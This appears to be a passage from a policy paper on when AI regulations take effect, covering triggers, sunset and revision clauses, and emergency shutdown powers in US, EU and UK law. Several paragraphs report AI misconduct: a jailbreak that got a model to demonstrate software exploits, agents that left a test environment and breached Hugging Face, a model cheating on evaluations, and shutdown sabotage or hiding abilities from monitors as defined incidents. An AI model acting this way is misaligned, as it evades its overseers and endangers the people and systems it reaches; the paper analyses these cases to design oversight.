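Whether a developer should prepare before the finding depends on how likely it thinks the finding is. Suppose the security work costs $100 million and six months off the market costs another $400 million. Preparing early costs $100 million whatever the tests show. Waiting costs $500 million if the model crosses the threshold and nothing if it doesn't, so preparing early is cheaper on average if the developer puts the chance of crossing above 20%. But if the developer expects the regulator to give unprepared companies an extra six months, waiting is always cheaper on average. Extensions meant to be fair to surprised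 companies would therefore discourage companies from preparing early.

The readiness trigger gives the developer six months' notice, three months less than it needs. The developer can make up some of the difference by working from draft standards, though it may have to redo the work if the final version differs.

### Dates that move and firms that wait

Twelve months' notice is useful only if the date does not change, and Colorado moved its start date and then replaced the law before it took effect. The EU also changed its date late. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives 27 July 2026 as the day the postponement took effect, six days before the high-risk duties were due to begin. Companies had spent the 250 days since the Commission proposed the postponement preparing for the original date.

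Firms couldn't safely stop preparing, because legislators might not pass the change in time. Negotiators had hoped for a deal in late April but disagreed about the rules for products, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut* (2026) describes months in which companies were unsure when the most demanding requirements would apply. In *EU agrees Digital Omnibus deal to simplify AI rules*, White & Case welcomed the clarity of the May agreement but still advised businesses to draw up a compliance plan.

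Companies that bet on a postponement saved money, which may make the new dates less believable. Companies may still prepare for a doubtful date if missing it would be expensive. With the costs in the example above, the developer should prepare for a fixed date if it sees more than a 20% chance that the date will hold.

The launch date also matters, because of the exemption for high-risk systems already on sale when the rules begin. A company planning to launch in September 2027 now knows its product will qualify. If the cut-off had depended on a Commission decision, the company could have designed its product without knowing whether it would be exempt.

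Another weakness of a readiness trigger is that companies help write the technical standards it depends on, and a company that dislikes a duty gains if that work goes slowly. Even a reasonable objection can add months. The Commission's long-stop dates would have limited what suppliers could gain from delay, but a readiness trigger without such a date would let the regulated industry help decide when regulation began.

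### Duties that wait for AI to do the work

O'Keefe and Frazier's *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* proposes another kind of readiness trigger, an automatability trigger, under which some rules would begin only when AI tools can cheaply do most of the work of complying with them. O'Keefe and Frazier generally disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but both expect AI agents to take over much of this work, such as testing models, watching for security incidents and writing reports.

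One example is a hypothetical law that would fine anyone who exports certain models' weights without permission. It would cover models trained with more than $10 million of computing that, compared with using the internet, make an untrained person at least 50% more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen or halve the cost of doing so. At present, human experts have to do much of the testing, which a large company can afford but a small one may not. The law would begin one month after the US Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated tool could identify the covered models. The tool would have to wrongly flag no more than 1% of harmless models and miss no more than 1% of covered ones. It would also have to be available to every company on fair terms, for no more than $10,000 per model.

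A compute threshold limits the burden by exempting companies that are probably too small to bear it, while this trigger would cap the cost of compliance for every company. Software companies would also know that there will be a market for compliance tools, so they may build them sooner. One month's notice may be enough if the tool does most of the compliance work.

The example's 1% limit on misses is very hard to verify. To be 95% confident that a tool misses fewer than 1% of covered models, officials would have to try it on about 300 models known to give that much help with pathogens and find no misses. By the time 300 such models existed, the law would be far too late. Altered versions of a few models would be too similar to count as 300 separate tests. The figures are placeholders, and the draft lets the Secretary use reasonable discretion, so a real law could accept weaker evidence. As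 written, though, the example has no long-stop date and might never take effect.

O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that dangerous abilities may arrive before the tools do. In the earlier worked example, delaying a duty from 2028 to 2032 makes sense only if imposing it a year too early is more than half as bad as imposing it a year too late. By 2032 the danger has arrived in two of the three cases, so waiting any longer for the tools makes sense only if a year too early is more than twice as bad as a year too late.

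Automatability triggers therefore suit duties that are expensive now but that automation will make cheap. Transparency reports are easy to automate, but they already cost a large developer little. Guarding a data centre is expensive but takes physical work, and AI can't shorten a six-month ban on releasing a model's weights. Testing models for dangerous capabilities is the most promising case. A legislature could reduce the danger of waiting for the trigger by making large developers test their models from a fixed date and using the trigger only to extend the duty to small ones. If the tools for automating tests came late, the companies most likely to reach a dangerous capability first would already be testing for it.

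### Giving firms more notice

The law could guarantee a minimum notice period, such as nine months after a finding. A developer could then finish the security work in time, but every day of notice adds a day to the activation lag. If AI's time horizon keeps doubling every four months, it grows almost fivefold in nine months. Minimum notice is easier to defend when progress is slow, or for paperwork changes that don't protect anyone directly.

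Officials could give developers notice before a trigger fires by publishing quarterly results for the best models on the trigger's own test. If novices' success rate rose from 2% to 4% and then 7%, a developer planning a larger model would have good reason to expect that model to pass 10%. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice already estimate when they will reach their next risk tier, but an official series would give all developers the same information. Any error in the test would also affect the published results. For a readiness trigger, officials could list the documents they consider necessary and report progress on each. The Commission's proposal did not require this.

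A safe harbour protects a company that follows an approved method. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that companies that properly use an approved compliance tool could face fewer inspections, or that regulators could presume they had complied unless evidence showed otherwise. A company that fed the tool misleading information would lose the protection. A safe harbour helps a company plan because it shows what will count as compliance, though not when the duty will begin. The approval should expire, since a method that worked on 2027 models may fail on 2029 models.

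A legislature could also use a safe harbour to reward early preparation. Developers would get extra time after the finding only if they had started work when an indicator reached a warning level and could show steady progress since then. This would correct the incentive in the worked example, where waiting was cheaper because every unprepared company could expect an extension.

Long-stop dates work best for readiness triggers, because the danger may already exist and the only question is how long the public should wait for documents. Adding a long-stop date to a capability trigger makes the law depend on a forecast again.

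A law can still set a date for the preparation. It could, for instance, require each large developer to design its security measures, find suppliers and rehearse the change by 1 January 2028, but require the measures themselves only after the capability trigger. If preparation took six of the nine months, a developer would need only three more after a finding, about as long as the 90-day clause allows.

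## Review, revision and sunset clauses

A developer that spends nine months preparing for a threshold needs to know how long it will last. Legislators have three ways to have a clause re-examined as AI changes. A review clause requires an official to study the law and report on it, but the law stays in force. A revision power lets an official change a number or a definition without a new statute. A sunset clause ends a duty on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

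Two American proposals contain sunset clauses. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would bar developers from deploying models above 10^26 FLOP unless they took part in an Energy Department testing programme. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, seven weeks before the text of the FRONTIER Act.

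| Clause | Who acts | How often | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 112 (review) | European Commission | Yearly for some lists, every four years for the whole Act | The law stays as it is |
| SB 53 (review) | California's Department of Technology advises the legislature | Yearly | The definitions stay |
| AI Act, Article 51(3) (revision) | European Commission, subject to a veto | "When necessary" | 10^25 FLOP stays |
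| AI Kill Switch Act (revision) | Secretary of Homeland Security | Within 90 days, then yearly | The definitions stay |
| FRONTIER Act (revision, upwards only) | Under Secretary of Commerce | Review at least every two years | 10^26 FLOP stays |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (revision) | Secretary of Energy proposes, Congress approves | At any time | 10^26 FLOP stays |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (sunset) | Congress | Once, after seven years | The programme ends |
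| Great American AI Act draft (sunset) | Congress | Once, after three years | The ban on state laws and the main federal duties end |

### Duties to review

The European Commission's *Article 112* page lists the AI Act's review calendar as it stood in April 2026. Every year the Commission must consider whether to change the lists of banned and high-risk uses. By August 2028 it must judge whether its AI Office has enough powers and resources. A report on the whole Act is due by August 2029 and every four years after that. The compute threshold isn't on the calendar, so the 2029 report will probably be the first scheduled review to cover it. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 each year, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2024, when the Act entered into force, will take about 4 × 10^22 FLOP in 2029.

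Legislators can amend the Act before a scheduled evaluation. They rewrote much of it in July 2026, two years before the first of the larger evaluations was due. The amending regulation (Council of the European Union, 2026) requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where product-safety laws make some of the high-risk duties unnecessary. The Commission has no such deadline for revising the compute threshold.

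California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine who is covered. The department must consider whether a developer could tell before training that it was covered, and whether outsiders could verify this. Both considerations favour compute thresholds over capability tests.

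The department can only advise the legislature. If it recommended a lower threshold in January 2027 and the legislature passed it that autumn, the change would ordinarily take effect in January 2028. At the same factor of 3, the compute needed for a dangerous ability would have fallen by two-thirds by then. If the legislature ignored the advice, the 10^26 threshold would remain in force, though opponents of a change would have to explain why they disagreed with a published report.

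### Powers to move a threshold

Under Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act, the European Commission must amend the thresholds when necessary "to reflect the state of the art", taking account of better algorithms and more efficient hardware. These instructions can conflict, because the Commission could defend either lowering a threshold to account for better algorithms or raising it to keep pace with the most advanced models.

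The European Commission's *Article 97* page sets out the procedure. The Commission consults national experts, adopts the change and notifies the European Parliament and the Council. The change takes effect unless either blocks it within three months, or six if one of them asks for more time. The Commission's power to make such changes lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically for another five unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before it ends. Either can revoke the power at any time.

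The Hawley-Blumenthal bill reverses that default by letting the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition of the covered models that would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. Such a resolution needs both chambers and normally the president's signature, so it is about as hard to pass as a new law. Congress could instead let a new threshold take effect unless both chambers and the president rejected it, which is how it already reviews most federal rules. It couldn't copy the European veto, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one chamber can't cancel an executive decision by itself.

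The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give officials the most freedom. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology" within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The Secretary would consider the burden on small businesses, the models' capabilities and how developers release their weights, and could raise or lower the thresholds. But if the first update were 386 days late, the average delay Gersen and O'Connell found, it would appear three weeks after the second was due.

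The definition in that bill may also come to cover fewer systems without being amended. It covers systems whose development used computing worth more than $100 million at the "prevailing market price". If that means the current price rather than the price during training, a system can drop out as computing gets cheaper, even though it is no less dangerous. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a model trained with $150 million of computing would fall below the threshold after about 15 months.

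The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise its thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. Under the version before the U.S. House of Representatives, the Under Secretary "may by regulation increase" the thresholds, and the periodic review covers only whether an increase is warranted. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan also mentions only increases.

Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP when the bill becomes law. If the compute needed falls by the same factor of 3 each year, the threshold will be nine times too high at the first two-year review and 81 times too high at the second. The bill requires the Under Secretary to take account of advances in algorithms, which would be a reason to lower the threshold, but it doesn't give the Under Secretary the power to lower it. The Under Secretary's best option would be to leave the threshold unchanged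 and ask Congress for a new law.

A power to raise the threshold but not lower it assures small companies below the threshold that no official will bring them under the law. It also lets an office facing dozens of harmless models above 10^26 reduce its workload. But officials can't use it to cover dangerous models that fall below the threshold. An increase may also be hard to reverse. Agencies can usually repeal their own rules, but if an official raised the threshold to 3 × 10^26 and then tried to restore the original figure, developers could argue in court that this was a forbidden decrease. Allowing decreases with a longer notice period, such as a year, would keep much of the certainty for small companies.

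The Under Secretary could still strengthen the duties of companies already covered, because the bill requires a yearly review of the minimum contents of safety frameworks and doesn't limit the direction of change.

### Laws with an end date

The Great American AI Act draft would preempt state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. States could still regulate how people use or deploy AI, and laws of general application would survive. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the sponsors meant to replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, along with California's requirement that developers summarise their training data. The preemption would end three years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from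 a budget bill, so a short period was probably easier to win support for.

The draft was still unpopular with safety groups. Brad Carson, a former congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would stop states from responding to new harms. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the House Democratic Commission on AI came out against the draft within hours.

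The federal duties to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and undergo audits would end on the same day as the preemption. This would give both sides a reason to negotiate a renewal, since companies would lose their protection from state laws and safety advocates would lose the federal audits. If the negotiations failed, the state laws would probably become enforceable again without a new vote. The Supreme Court allowed this for a Kansas ban on alcohol in *In re Rahrer* (1891), after Congress removed the federal obstacle.

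Three years is too short to learn much about the audits, though. If officials took 688 days to write the licensing rules, as estimated earlier for the FRONTIER Act, about 13 months would remain, enough for two rounds of the twice-yearly audits that DLA Piper describes. Congress would have to start debating the renewal before seeing the second. The FRONTIER Act may avoid this problem by having no end date, since its sponsors' summary mentions no expiry for either the federal duties or the ban on new state duties.

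The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would end its programme seven years after enactment but leave in place the ban on deploying a model without taking part in the programme. A court would almost certainly treat the ban as lapsing too, though a careful drafter would state this in the bill.

A seven-year law enacted in 2027 ends in 2034. In the earlier worked example, the danger arrives in 2028, 2032 or 2042. If it arrives in 2028 or 2032, it already exists when the law ends, and each year without a replacement costs 10. If AGI and its dangers come in 2042, the law will have been out of force for eight years. Expiry then avoids eight needless years of the duty, at a cost of *c* each. But if officials take four years to impose the duty again, as they did after a missed trigger in the example, the delay costs 40. Expiry is the better choice only if

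8*c* > 40, which means *c* > 5.

That would make a year under an unnecessary rule at least half as bad as a year's delay in introducing a necessary one. This might be true of a halt to training, but it isn't true of a duty to let the government test a model.

Seven years without the danger arriving would also be easy to misread. Suppose that in 2027 the drafters thought it equally likely to arrive in 2028, 2032, 2042 or never. If it has not arrived by 2034, the probabilities of 2042 and never have both doubled from 25% to 50%. Opponents of renewal could fairly say that the pessimists had been wrong about the early dates, but the chance of the danger arriving within the next eight years would still be 50%, as it was in 2027.

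### What happens when temporary laws come up for renewal

Jacob Gersen made the theoretical case for expiry in his article *Temporary Legislation* (2007). A legislature that has to decide twice can use what it learned in between, and he thought this especially useful for newly recognised risks, when legislators know little and may be overreacting to a recent shock. The disadvantage is that passing the law again takes political effort. Sofia Ranchordás, in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), also favours temporary rules for new technologies if legislators evaluate them properly, but she warns that legislators often add sunset clauses mainly to win votes.

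American surveillance law has been through many such renewals. The Patriot Act, which Congress passed weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, had 16 provisions that were to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. It then repeatedly extended the other two, including the one the government used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress seriously reassessed them only after Edward Snowden leaked details of the collection in 2013. With the provisions about to expire in June 2015, Congress ended bulk collection as part of the next extension. The two provisions lapsed in March 2020 because the House and Senate couldn't agree on another extension, not because anyone had found them useless.

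Section 702, which covers the surveillance of foreigners abroad, followed a similar course. Congress renewed it in 2012 without changes. By 2024 critics had enough support to force a House vote on requiring warrants to search the collected data for Americans' communications, which failed in a 212-212 tie. The expiry date guaranteed the vote, but the critics' support came from years of disclosures about how officials had used the power.

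These cases suggest that a sunset clause leads to real reassessment when legislators have new information and somebody wants to use it. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would supply information through a yearly report to Congress, although much of the underlying testing would be classified. Texas goes further by having a permanent commission with its own staff review each state agency before its expiry date, usually every 12 years. The legislature has abolished dozens of agencies.

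Surveillance law is an imperfect comparison because intelligence agencies want to keep their powers and lobby hard for renewal, whereas an AI company benefits when a safety duty expires. Supporters of the duty would need a majority in both chambers to renew it, while opponents could let it lapse by delaying the vote. Renewal can stall even when a law has little organised opposition. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share information about cyber threats, and Roll Call reports that objections to a federal cybersecurity agency helped block the law's long-term renewal.

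Renewal can also preserve an outdated threshold. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 required some states and counties to get federal approval before changing their election rules. Congress renewed this temporary requirement four times, most recently in 2006, when the Senate voted 98 to 0 to extend it for 25 years. Congress gathered thousands of pages of evidence for that renewal but kept a formula that selected the places using data from elections between 1964 and 1972. In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down the formula as out of date, which left the requirement without effect. Congress would make a similar mistake if it renewed an AI law in 2034 and kept a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 3 each year, the threshold would by then be more than 2,000 times too high.

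### Expiry keyed to evidence

A duty can also end when tests repeatedly fail to find the danger. For example, a law could require strong security for model weights until three yearly studies in a row found that the best models didn't help novices make a biological weapon. Nobody would have to choose an end date in advance, because the duty would end in a few years if the danger were decades away and continue if it were close.

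This example uses the earlier study of 30 novices, sets the danger threshold at a 10% chance of success, and counts a result as negative only if no novice succeeds.

| True success rate with the model | Chance that one study is negative | Chance that three in a row are negative |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 40% |
| 5% | 21% | 1% |
| 10% | 4% | Under 0.01% |

With three studies, a model at the danger line is almost never released from the duty, but a nearly harmless model also remains subject to it most of the time.

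Those figures apply only if models stay the same, but each year's study would test a newer one. If the true success rate is 1% in the first year, 2% in the second and 4% in the third, there is about a 12% chance that all three studies are negative and the duty ends. If the rate keeps doubling, it reaches 16% two years later. Past negative results are therefore weak evidence about future models when progress is fast. The law would need a margin, such as also requiring models to fail an easier test they would be expected to pass well before becoming dangerous.

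If all three studies share a fault, such as poor prompting, three negative results are hardly more reassuring than one. Developers shouldn't run the studies or choose who does. The law should also specify that a missing or inconclusive study doesn't count as negative. Otherwise a government could end the duty by cutting the testers' budget.

The duty to test AI systems should outlast the duty to secure them. The EU did something similar with BSE (mad cow disease). In 2013, after years of falling case numbers, it allowed most member states to stop testing healthy slaughtered cattle but required them to keep testing higher-risk animals, such as those that died on farms. If AI testing continues, a later positive result can bring the security duty back. The law could then relax its requirements when progress was slow, as Bengio and colleagues wanted, and tighten them again if progress sped up.

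Bringing a duty back takes time, however. In the earlier example, a developer that had dismantled its security would need another nine months to rebuild it. The law could shorten that delay by requiring developers to keep their security plans and suppliers ready after the main duty ends.

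## Standby powers for defined emergencies

A legislature can enact a standby power, which lets officials order a developer to restrict or shut down a model, but only after a defined emergency or finding. Officials could use it when a model is already breaking into computers and a duty that takes nine months to restore would come too late. Two bills in Congress contain such a power, and Anthropic has drafted a third version, but none is law. When the US government decided in June 2026 that two of Anthropic's models were a security risk, it used export controls instead.

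### The export-control order of June 2026

At 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It had released Fable 5 to the general public that week. It had given Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, to a much smaller group. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

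The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, researchers at Amazon had found one that let Fable 5 identify weaknesses in software and demonstrate how to exploit them. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*, by Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026), reports the response of Anthropic, which had an interest in making the government's reasons look weak. The company said that the letter did not explain the concern in detail, and that officials had described only one method, orally, which was to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It added that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other public models could do the same without a jailbreak.

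The order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Companies that had built Fable 5 into their own software also lost access. The Commerce Department lifted the controls later in June, after nearly three weeks.

The government acted quickly without a purpose-built power. But it used a law about foreigners against a danger that had little to do with nationality, since an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak. If Anthropic's account is right, the company also received no detailed written reasons that it could answer. A standby power can require the government to give such reasons, set an end date and allow an appeal.

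### Three versions of the power

| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | A present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | A "covered incident" that has occurred, such as a model sabotaging its own shutdown | A foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the same scale |
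| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Evidence | A preliminary determination, then a written finding | A determination after consulting Commerce and the intelligence director | Whatever persuades the judge |
| Measures | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | Slow, restrict or shut down the system | Block release or use |
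| Duration | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | No limit stated | Not reported |
| Appeal | A hearing at the department, then a court | A petition to the Secretary, or a court | The judge rules before the order starts |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the danger must come from one of three things: help, of a kind not publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading control. The harm must also come from a single incident, so ten attacks that each did $200 million of damage would not reach the threshold.

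Before serving a provisional order, the Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close. Suppose the Secretary serves the order on 1 March. The developer has until 11 March to request a hearing, and if it waits until the last day, the Secretary has until 10 April to decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The provisional order lapses on 15 April at the latest. If the Secretary issues a final order that day, it lasts until 14 July, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times by making a new finding on the current facts.

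Under the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, courts may review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order is issued. A developer could therefore be shut down for 45 days before a judge looked at the evidence. The June suspension would have ended within that period.

The timetable can also work against the government. The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in force. If the developer has asked for a hearing, the Secretary must also decide the case first. If the decision in this example came on 16 April, six days late, the provisional order would already have lapsed. The Secretary couldn't issue another unless the facts were materially different, even if the model was as dangerous as before.

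Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, a company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider an emergency order, but must obey it in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The response must be proportionate to the incident, but the bill sets no expiry date for orders and doesn't require the Secretary to lift one when the danger has passed.

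Anthropic's draft became public on 16 October, when Politico reported on it. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* says that the draft covers only risks from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. If so, the FRONTIER Act would cover a model that helped someone make nerve gas, but the draft would not. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask for a suspension, and no other part of the government could impose one. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

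Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar negotiated over a fourth version. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan, describes a power that would let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test their products. The senators were also discussing a role for federal courts when the government wanted to block a model's release. In *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, Gold (2026) expected a bill as early as mid-September. Six days later, in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, Everett and Gold (2026) reported that the chance to act before the November elections had nearly disappeared.

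The elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author. The known changes concern state laws, incident reports and audits, so the emergency power may survive unchanged. Ted Lieu, the sponsor of the Kill Switch Act, wants it passed before the current Congress ends.

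President Trump has said that existing powers are adequate, and overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues count 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats for the Democrats, so supporters would need at least 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs, though not clear ones, that "kill switches" could win that much support.

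### Whether the definitions fit the incidents so far

As worded, the Kill Switch Act might cover neither the Hugging Face attack nor the problem with Anthropic's models, although Lieu and his Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, said when they introduced it in July that it addressed both.

A covered incident has to happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) OpenAI said that the attack on Hugging Face occurred during an internal evaluation of its models' hacking abilities. The government could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left by the time they reached another company's servers. That reading is sensible, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI's lawyers would say that the evaluation still counted as testing after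 the agents left that environment.

OpenAI would have another defence, because the bill covers companies that make the technology in question available to others, and most of the agents came from a model that OpenAI had not released. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises both doubts. The bill could remove them by ending the exclusion for testing as soon as a system affects anything outside the test, and by covering models that a company uses only internally.

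The jailbreak of Fable 5 doesn't fit the definition any better. The model had not resisted a shutdown or hidden anything from its monitors, and nobody had reported deaths or large losses. The remaining category is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. But a jailbroken model is usually doing what its user wants, and Amazon's researchers may themselves have been doing structured testing.

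The bill's revenue test could exempt the developers of new models. It covers a company that earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase means the particular system, a model released in June 2026 would have earned nothing in 2025, so its developer would be exempt when the model's abilities were least familiar. If it means all the company's large systems together, revenue from older systems would count, and releasing a new model would not create an exemption.

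Outside evaluations, the definition of a covered incident is very broad. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating on METR's tests wouldn't count, because it happened in an evaluation. If the same model cheated in the same way while writing software for a customer, it would be pursuing a goal that nobody intended, and the Secretary could call that a covered incident. The main protection against an absurd order would then be the requirement that the response be proportionate.

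The FRONTIER Act handles the Hugging Face case better because it covers internal use and has no general exclusion for tests. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on an online forum, points out that three of the bill's four kinds of reportable incident, including loss of control, require no harm. The analysis also notes that the government would learn about a model that broke out of its test environment, but could suspend the model only if it found a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

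No incident that the leading developers have disclosed has done that much harm, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). But the test concerns future harm. The Secretary could argue that agents able to break into a platform from which many companies download software might do a billion dollars of damage next time. OpenAI could reply that it had already stopped them. Both arguments are reasonable, and the bill doesn't say how likely the damage has to be.

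For the jailbreak, the argument would be about whether the help was "publicly available", and a court might have to settle it. Anthropic's claim that GPT-5.5 could do the same work would become a legal defence. But the bill's separate exception for public information counts only sources other than AI models of this kind, which suggests that the drafters didn't want the existence of one dangerous model to count as a defence for another.

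### Whether they leave time to act

The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Under a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, but the catastrophe itself can be further in the future. A judge might instead give "imminent" its ordinary meaning and require harm within days or weeks.

The difference matters most for biological weapons. Suppose tests in March show that a model gives novices a 20% chance of making one, and that the work takes six months. The Secretary can suspend the model in March under the literal reading, but might have to wait until late summer under the narrow one, when a terrorist would already have all the advice. A drafter could prevent this by requiring the risk to be present without requiring the harm to be near. Anthropic's draft, as CNA describes it, requires a risk that is both foreseeable and imminent,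 so it depends even more on how a judge reads "imminent".

Under the Kill Switch Act, officials would have to wait even longer when a model helps a terrorist. In most cases, this counts as a covered incident only once the model's conduct has killed at least ten people or done $100 million of damage. For models that escape control, however, the bill allows action before any harm, since hiding an ability from monitors is already a covered incident.

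Aviation shows that officials may hesitate to act even when they have the power and a warning. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed and killed 189 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) soon estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the planes fly while Boeing worked on the software. A second one crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people, and the FAA grounded the fleet three days later, after most other countries had done so. The ban lasted 20 months. The FAA had the legal authority to ground the planes sooner, but it had no rule for how much risk was too much for a plane to stay in service.

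### How long emergencies last

The usual fear is that governments will keep emergency powers after an emergency ends. In 1973 a US Senate committee found that four declared emergencies were still in effect, the oldest from 1933, and that some 470 special powers depended on them. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Under the Act, a declared emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and Congress is supposed to consider every six months whether to end it.

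The yearly expiry has had little effect, because a president can renew an emergency just by giving notice. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and his successors renewed it every year for more than four decades. When President Trump declared an emergency in February 2019 to build a wall on the Mexican border, 31 earlier ones were still in force. Congress voted to end that emergency, but he vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override the veto.

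Export controls have a similar history. The statute authorizing them lapsed in 2001, and presidents kept the rules in force under a declared emergency until Congress passed a permanent law in 2018.

Most of these long emergencies support sanctions on foreigners, who have little influence in Congress. An American AI company whose main product was offline would sue and lobby at once, so an order against it would probably not last for decades. Given the record, the FRONTIER Act's design is still better than the Kill Switch Act's. It requires new written reasons for each 90-day renewal, and a court can examine them. The Kill Switch Act allows an order with no end date, which doesn't need even the yearly notice.

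The United Kingdom's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 has tighter limits. It lets ministers make emergency regulations during, after or just before an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security. Damage to human welfare includes disruption to communications and to supplies of energy, money and food, so a large AI-driven cyberattack could qualify. The regulations must be necessary, urgent and proportionate. They lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones.

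No government used these powers in the Act's first twenty years. During the Covid-19 pandemic, ministers relied on public health law and a new statute instead, arguing in part that they had seen the danger coming in time to legislate. A government that had watched AI's hacking abilities improve for years might make the same argument. The Act's phrase "about to occur" is still a useful model because it lets officials act before the harm without a long argument about the meaning of "imminent".

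That Act does not treat AI shutdown as a separate emergency. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, came closer. It would let ministers direct operators of essential services, including large data centres, when a cyber threat endangers national security. This power might cover a dangerous model running in Britain, but it could not cover one running in Virginia, so Britain would also need cooperation from the developer or the US government.

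### Abuse and paralysis

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries that a government could shut down a model because it disliked the company or what the model said. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, which Cato wrote after the November elections, cites the recent treatment of Anthropic as a warning. Cato wants the government to prove its case to a judge before any shutdown, under an unambiguous threshold. It concedes that strict protection of free speech would slow the response to a safety incident.

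Anthropic's draft meets most of these demands, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in them after June. But its threshold of $1 billion in damage is clear only after an attack. Before one, a judge has to decide how probable that much damage is and how probable it has to be. The statute could make this easier by stating a probability or by naming observable signs, such as a model having copied its weights to an outside server.

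Whether a judge should rule before a shutdown begins depends on how often the official requesting it is right. Suppose that a needless shutdown costs $50 million a day, that a real danger does $1 billion of damage a day until the model stops, and that judges always reach the correct answer. The table gives the average loss under three procedures.

| Chance that the danger is real | Judge decides first, after 3 days | Order first, no court for 45 days | Order first, judge decides within 7 days |
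|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $150 million | $2.1 billion | $330 million |
| 20% | $600 million | $1.8 billion | $280 million |
| 50% | $1.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $175 million |

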